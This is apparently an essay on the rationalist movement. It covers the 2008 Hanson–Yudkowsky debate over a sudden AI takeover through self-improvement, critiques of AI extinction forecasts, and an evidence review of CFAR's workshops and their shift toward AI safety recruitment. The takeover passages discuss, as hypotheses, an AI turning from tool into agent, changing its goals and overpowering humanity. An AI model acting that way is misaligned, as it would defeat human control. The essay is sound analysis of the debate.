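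In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, the best-known post about the wider aim, Yudkowsky asked what one could teach people, without ever mentioning religion, that would cause them to lose their religion. He proposed surveying the students five years later and comparing them with a control group. He saw religion as a sign of poor reasoning in general, even among scientists, and one of his examples was Robert Aumann, a religious economist who won a Nobel Prize. The post is part of *The Craft and the Community*, a series from March and April 2009 about building groups that would improve the practice of rationality.

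When LessWrong was new, Yudkowsky banned discussion there of artificial general intelligence and the singularity (a sudden leap in technology, usually brought about by AI) until the end of April 2009, according to LessWrong's *topic that must not be named*. He observed the ban himself in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, where he recalled raising money for "a nonprofit organization that may not be named". The ban gave the site a chance to become something other than an AI forum, which fits his stated wish to serve many causes. But it lasted only a couple of months, and the old essays that filled the site contained plenty about AI.

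This makes it hard to tell whether the strategy worked in the way he described. Readers who came to worry about AI may have reached that view through their own reasoning, or they may have adopted it from an author they admired. The experiment he proposed for religion would also work for AI risk. Researchers would teach people to reason without mentioning AI, then check whether they became more worried about it than a control group. Without an experiment like this, widespread concern about AI among LessWrong readers is weak evidence that good reasoning leads to concern.

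### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson had read the same research and was not persuaded. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how fast an AI could improve itself. In Hanson's summary, both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

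Hanson took the outside view. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) had described the history of world output as three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each much faster than the last. Hanson thought another jump was likely within a century, after which the economy might double in a week to a month. He expected enormous change but not a takeover by one small group, because information had leaked too easily for that when farming and industry spread, and he expected it to leak again.

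His test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could let a small team get far ahead of everyone else, this team was in an ideal position to do it. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

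Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for theses and Christmas shopping because the next case resembles the previous ones. Past growth trends had all depended on human brains running at the same speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, he was sure progress would speed up, though he could not say by how much. He called this kind of reasoning, from causes to rough conclusions without numbers, the "weak inside view". He argued that evolution had produced brains and brains had produced science, but science had hardly begun to redesign the brain. An AI that understood its own code could improve its own ability to make improvements.

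He also offered a simple model. Suppose that technology reaches the level y = f(t) after researchers have worked at a steady pace for a time t. If the technology itself now does the research, its level sets the rate of progress, so that dy/dt = f(y). When f is exponential,

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

where C depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity, though physical limits would stop it before then. Yudkowsky noted that the result depends on f. If returns grow less than proportionally, the self-improving version is slower than the original.

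Hanson objected that anyone can predict an explosion by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. Real economies contain dozens of such loops, and they usually add up to steady exponential growth. Even twenty brilliant insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply its power by only about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. He expected AI to depend mostly on a large body of accumulated knowledge that developers would share.

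Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky thought people fooled themselves in several ways into believing they could build AI without understanding intelligence, and one of his examples was running the best neural networks on a supercomputer as powerful as the brain. Today's leading systems are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of data, and nobody fully understands how they work. Hanson was right that AI would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge, and several companies now have models of similar strength, as he would have expected. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how much a general learning method could learn on its own.

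### Why they did not agree

Both men believed that two rational people should not agree to disagree. The idea comes from a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities for everything, and each updates them correctly on the evidence they see. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

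The theorem holds because a rational person's opinion is evidence. Yudkowsky explained this with a fair coin that has already landed. Anna says the probability of heads is 80%, so she must have seen evidence that favours heads by 4 to 1. Ben hears this and answers 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If he has taken her evidence fully into account, his own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and Anna should move to 25% as well.

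Now suppose Ben thinks that Anna overrates her evidence, and counts it as only 2 to 1. His answer of 25% then implies that his own evidence favours tails by 6 to 1. If Anna knows this and still thinks hers is worth 4 to 1, she ends up with odds of 4 to 6, or 40%. They can go on disagreeing for ever because they disagree about how far to trust Anna.

Hanson had studied this problem for years. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), he and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that typical disagreements are not honest, because most arise when people assume that they reason better than others, an assumption they would criticise in anyone else.

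Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky followed the pattern. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had an economist's habit of treating minds as black boxes that never get smarter. Hanson thought the idea that a few brilliant insights could change the world would flatter "Einstein wannabes". They still disagreed widely when they stopped, and were still on opposite sides when they debated the question again in person in 2011.

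Aumann's theorem implies that something went wrong, but not who was at fault. Both men knew the research on bias about as well as anyone outside psychology, and each could use it to explain why the other was mistaken. The research gives people many reasons to distrust a judgment but no agreed way to decide how much. This is only one case, but it is informative because few people have probably tried harder to disagree properly.

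### The charge of overconfidence

At the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson pointed out that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky, and asked what he knew that they didn't and why he couldn't share any revolutionary clues he had. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people give Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight, because his record of dramatic forecasts is mixed and includes an early prediction of advanced nanotechnology by 2010.

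In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky had disowned one such forecast of his own, a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. "This statement now seems to me like complete gibberish", he wrote, because he could not see how he had ever thought he could be so precise. In the debate he therefore kept to rough conclusions. He said he tested them by asking himself how he knew each one, whether he was worried about having to explain it away later, and how indignant he would be if it turned out false.

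This is a fair reply to people who hold Yudkowsky's old dates against him, but it does less to answer the charge that he is too sure of the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for an international halt. They reason that developers grow these systems by training and cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. They present the book's detailed story about an AI that wipes out humanity as an illustration, not a prediction. They say an outcome can be much easier to predict than the path to it, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

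Critics can reply that physicists' confidence that ice cubes melt rests on many observations, which predictions of extinction from AI lack. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky suggested that when experts give odds of a million to one without hard data or a precisely confirmed model, the true odds are more like 20 to 1. By that rough rule, near-certainty of extinction should fall to about 95%. Even a large correction for overconfidence would therefore leave a serious risk, unless the argument itself is wrong.

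In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Robin Hanson wrote that a sudden takeover would require an AI to find a way to improve itself that was far better than any before and worked across a very wide range of tasks. The AI would also have to turn from a tool into an agent and change its goals radically. Hanson considered this combination unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same kind of objection in *Burdensome Details*, where he argued that each added detail makes a prediction less probable, and Hanson's argument applies it to Yudkowsky's own view of AI risk.

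### When people in the room react

AI risk is no longer an obscure subject. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that September, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed him.

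The smoke experiment may help to explain how quickly these leaders followed once one of them had spoken. It does not explain why their companies go on building more powerful systems. The leaders have noticed the danger and said so, but a company that stops on its own may fall behind its rivals. Solving this incentive problem would require an agreement that binds all the companies, which better reasoning by individuals cannot provide. Sceptics like Hanson, who has been arguing about the subject with Yudkowsky since 2008, have not neglected it either.

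## What did CFAR's workshops teach, did they reduce bias, and how did they come to serve AI safety?

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. They set out to provide the practice that Yudkowsky later admitted his essays lacked. In *I do not say this lightly... but if you're looking for superpowers* (2012), the organisers of a camp that year promised much more practice and exercise than the Sequences offer.

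In *Why CFAR?*, a December 2013 appeal for donations, Salamon said CFAR's long-term goal was to create people who could solve important problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". These people would need to be competent, form accurate beliefs and want to do good. The first workshops had worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. CFAR said that by the end of 2013, newcomers, including a police officer and a Spanish teacher, were mostly happy with the workshops too.

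### A workshop and its techniques

A standard workshop is a retreat of about four and a half days. Salamon, writing for CFAR in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), describes about 25 guests living alongside about a dozen staff and volunteers. She gives total attendance at programmes of at least this length as about 1,900, with some people counted more than once. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a guest writes that classes had six to ten students and took up about six hours a day. In the best ones, the instructor gave examples for 20 minutes, and then students practised in pairs for 40.

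One simple technique, the trigger-action plan, ties an action to a definite cue, such as "when I hang up my coat, I put my keys in the bowl". Someone who merely resolves to stop losing their keys has no particular moment to act on that resolution. Psychologists had studied such plans for years under the name "implementation intentions".

In goal factoring, people list the goals that an action serves and look for a better way to reach each one. When CFAR announced new workshops in September 2025, Salamon applied the technique to the decision to attend. She suggested that people who mainly wanted a break could go camping with friends, and that people who wanted to support a rationality movement could start a local meetup.

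In double crux, two people who disagree each look for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. Suppose two partners in a shop disagree about opening on Sundays. If both would change their minds depending on whether Sunday customers are new or would otherwise have come on Saturday, they can test this by opening for a few Sundays. Salamon's colleague John Salvatier thinks the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky lacked this kind of cooperation, because each used the other as a foil for explaining his own position and spent too little time trying to understand the other's.

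The inner simulator is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that predicts what will happen without deliberate reasoning. People can use it to test a plan. Suppose a consultant has promised a client a report by Friday the 14th. She pictures herself that evening with the report unfinished and asks how surprised she would be. If she wouldn't be very surprised, she asks what went wrong in that scene. Perhaps a colleague sent his figures late, so she asks him today to send them by the 7th. Then she pictures failure again, and this time the client has asked for changes to the draft, as clients did with her last three reports. She can't prevent that, so she moves the deadline to the 21st. She repeats this until failure would surprise her.

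Her second correction relies on what happened with earlier reports, which is the outside view that Yudkowsky recommended. Imagining what could go wrong may not be enough without it, because students who predicted when they would finish their theses were too optimistic even about the worst case.

This use of the inner simulator targets a known bias, the planning fallacy. Double crux targets motivated reasoning, because people who have named what would change their minds find it harder to keep inventing defences. The Austin guest also took a class on question substitution, the tendency to answer an easier question than the one asked, and realised that he judged other people's happiness by imagining himself in their place. But trigger-action plans are about habits, and goal factoring is mostly about motivation and choosing what to do. Other classes have people do things they have been avoiding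 or pay attention to vague feelings that something is wrong.

Hoffman, an early guest, praised the classes in *CFAR* as much more specific and practical than those of 2011, but was disappointed that much of the material on forming accurate beliefs seemed to have given way to personal effectiveness.

### Did the workshops reduce bias?

CFAR has run one randomised trial. In 2012 it admitted 15 applicants at random to its first camps and kept 17 others as a control group. A year later, there was no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise. A trial this small is more likely than not to miss any effect smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a short course. CFAR's staff had expected to learn little and mainly wanted to find out what to test next. The trial did show gains in emotional stability and in self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle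 one's problems. But Dan Keys, a CFAR research associate, points out in *2015 Longitudinal Study* (2015) that the trial measured so many outcomes in so few people that some of the gains could easily be false positives.

For the 2015 study, Keys surveyed people about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

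Keys reported each change as d, the number of standard deviations by which the average rose. Conscientiousness rose by 0.24 and overall life satisfaction by 0.17. The largest gain, 0.45, was in how often people said they used effective approaches to projects, such as planning for obstacles. Income and hours worked did not change significantly. Of the 24 measures in his summary, 13 improved significantly, far more than the one or so expected by chance.

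None of the improvements was in a measure of bias. The survey tested calibration, anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number, as in the wheel of fortune experiment), framing (the effect of how a choice is presented) and one kind of logical reasoning. Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that no one could improve just by having seen a question before. Participants showed no significant bias on calibration, anchoring or framing even before the workshop, either because they had little or because the groups were too small to reveal it. Either way, the survey could hardly have shown an improvement on those three.

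Most people got the logic question wrong. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 60 people in each group, the test was more likely than not to miss any improvement smaller than about 17 percentage points. The study therefore provides no evidence that the workshops reduced bias, and only weak evidence that they didn't.

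Keys also considered four reasons why the gains might be misleading. One was that people might have given the answers they thought looked good. He argued that they had the same motive in both surveys, so the effect should largely cancel out. He conceded that this argument fails where the workshop had taught people which answer was desirable. This applies to planning for obstacles, which CFAR taught directly and which rose more than any other part of the project measure. CFAR was also surveying participants' friends, whose answers would be better evidence.

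The people who didn't answer the second survey may have benefited less. If we assume that none of them changed, the gain in conscientiousness falls from 0.24 to 0.17, and the gain in approaches to projects from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys thought this assumption was too pessimistic. For the last two workshops, CFAR kept following up until 88% of people had answered, and the average gain there was the same as in the whole sample.

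People in their twenties might also have improved without a workshop. Keys replied that conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age, and that people who answered after a longer gap had not gained more. This is a good argument against slow, steady growth as the explanation, but it does not rule out other changes. For instance, satisfaction with romantic life rose mainly because the share of participants in a relationship went from 58% to 67%, and young people often find partners without attending a workshop.

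Keys's reply on regression to the mean was his weakest. People who sign up when their lives feel stuck will tend to feel better later whatever they do. Many participants had signed up months ahead, which gave them time to recover before the first survey. But Keys relied on the guesses of five staff members to judge whether participants arrived at a low point. The staff leaned very slightly towards saying they arrived at a high point, and stressed how unsure they were.

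The Austin guest had been impressed that satisfaction with work rose by 0.36, slightly more than the 0.3 or so by which antidepressants outperform a placebo. A commenter objected that the antidepressant figure comes from trials with control groups. The guest agreed and suggested comparing people who attend CFAR with those who attend an ordinary rationalist gathering. This would show whether the classes help or whether people mostly benefit from each other's company.

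### Trials of other debiasing training

Psychologists outside CFAR have tested training aimed at particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about three biases. The first covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks), explaining other people's behaviour by their character, and believing oneself less biased than others. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and assuming that others think as one does. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by about 19% at both times. The games probably worked better because they gave people practice and personal feedback.

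Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge ran a harder test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), which examined whether people use the training when nobody has reminded them of it. They trained graduate students against confirmation bias, some before and some after the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their first hypothesis.

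This is encouraging, but there are few studies like it. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), Hans Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet looked for evidence that the effects of such training last and carry over to new situations. Only 12 studies met their standards, nearly all of them on games, and just one tested transfer to a different setting. They found too little evidence to conclude that the training substantially improves real-life decisions.

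A short course can therefore reduce some biases, at least on tests similar to the training. CFAR's best classes plausibly did the same, but CFAR covered many more subjects in a few days and never measured bias well enough to find out.

### How CFAR came to serve AI safety

Salamon began working on AI risk in 2008, when she estimates the field had about five full-time workers. She says that she initially worked on CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion, and that she wanted to provide a community where people worried about AI would feel less isolated. Leah, an instructor for a year, recalls that some colleagues saw CFAR as their best way to reduce existential risk. That was not her reason for working there, and she told people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain".

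Salamon writes that a large majority of donations to CFAR between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. By June 2022 CFAR had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, and more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. Effective altruists also provided much of the workshop income. Salamon thinks they minded the $3,900 fee less because they saw it as a contribution to doing good.

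CFAR made its connection to AI safety official in December 2016, when *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* announced that it would concentrate on the fairly small number of people working on existential risk, especially AI researchers and students, and on effective altruists choosing careers. CFAR reasoned that poor collective thinking held back AI safety more than a shortage of supporters did. Recruiting people who merely repeated that AI was dangerous would not help much if they could not work out together what to do about it. CFAR continued its general workshops, partly because it valued a varied community and partly because it needed the money.

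This differs from Yudkowsky's 2009 plan, in which many causes would each help to create rationalists and share the benefits. One donor, a lawyer who had attended an early camp, said he would probably stop giving. He argued that if nearly everyone at CFAR cared most about AI risk, they would be tempted to keep only the reasoning methods that led people to care about it too. They would also miss methods that people with other interests might invent. And because progress on AI risk is hard to measure, CFAR would have trouble discovering that a method did not work.

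Supporters replied that people can plan together more easily when they know they are all committed to the same cause. They also credited CFAR with helping the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk whose leaders had attended workshops. The institute's conference on AI led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million for safety research. This was an achievement for AI safety, but it is not evidence that the workshops improved anyone's reasoning.

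Salamon's later account, which she called guesswork, supports the donor. *Comment reply* (Salamon, 2022) describes internal double crux, a technique she had developed in which people hold a conversation between their gut expectations and their more abstract beliefs. She ran many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She had meant it to improve their thinking, but she gave it a prominent place in workshops for computer scientists and MIRI's summer fellows largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. In hindsight, she thought it often helped people talk themselves into things they already had a motive to believe. One man who had burned out working on AI safety stopped worrying about the burnout after a session with her, returned to the work, and burned out again about a year later.

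She gave several reasons why CFAR had achieved less than she had hoped. People who change how their minds work also change the faculties they need to judge whether the change was good. Instructors wanted people to admire their techniques, and participants wanted to belong. Most importantly, CFAR chose its classes mainly by whether staff found them convincing and guests seemed to like them and be changed by them, and too rarely by whether they helped anyone solve a difficult problem in the outside world. She had hoped that concern about AI would prevent this, but it could take years to learn whether a class had helped to make AI safer, while she could see at once whether it had made someone more interested in an AI safety career.

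She also admitted that she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks at workshops that served partly to recruit for MIRI between 2018 and 2020, because she wanted participants to think well of MIRI's researchers.

Her criticism in 2025 was more personal. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time and had judged guests mostly by whether they might do good work on AI safety, donate, or spread the community's ideas. She had been too tired to take much interest in people with other skills. She thinks this narrowed the community and encouraged guests to expect others to tell them how to think.

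### The restart

CFAR ran few workshops after 2020. In November 2025 it held what it called its first mainline workshop since 2022, and a second followed near Austin in January 2026. In June it announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October 2026. About two thirds of the new curriculum is old material. The instructors now work very part-time, and guests pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income.

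Salamon says the new CFAR does not aim to recruit people for AI safety or persuade them to take better action on AI policy. She would rather close it than go back to the old approach. CFAR could close, because she has also given up the argument that brought in most of its money. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, and the November workshop had lost about $28,400.

Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook and was its longtime curriculum director, would not send anyone he loves to the new workshops. In comments on the September 2025 announcement, he wrote that some staff had often put their own agendas, sometimes undisclosed, ahead of participants' interests. He thought that for more than 95% of participants this had not been a problem, but he did not trust assurances that things had changed, because he had heard them before. His charge is hard to assess because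 he left in 2019 and declined to give details, but he had worked with much of the current staff.

Salamon denied that CFAR had neglected its duty of care. She said she had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. She accepted that workshops carry some risk. She knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a programme, among about 1,800 people, and of a third in someone who had signed up but not yet attended. These numbers are too small to show whether workshops raise the risk. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first.

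The evidence on the new workshops is still informal. Salamon reports that the November guests' favourite activity was taking turns helping each other, ten minutes at a time, with whatever they wanted to work on. The Austin guest estimates that talking to instructors during this activity saved at least 20 hours of research work, but adds that similar advice was probably available elsewhere and that, given a day of flights from Australia, the trip may not have been worth the time.
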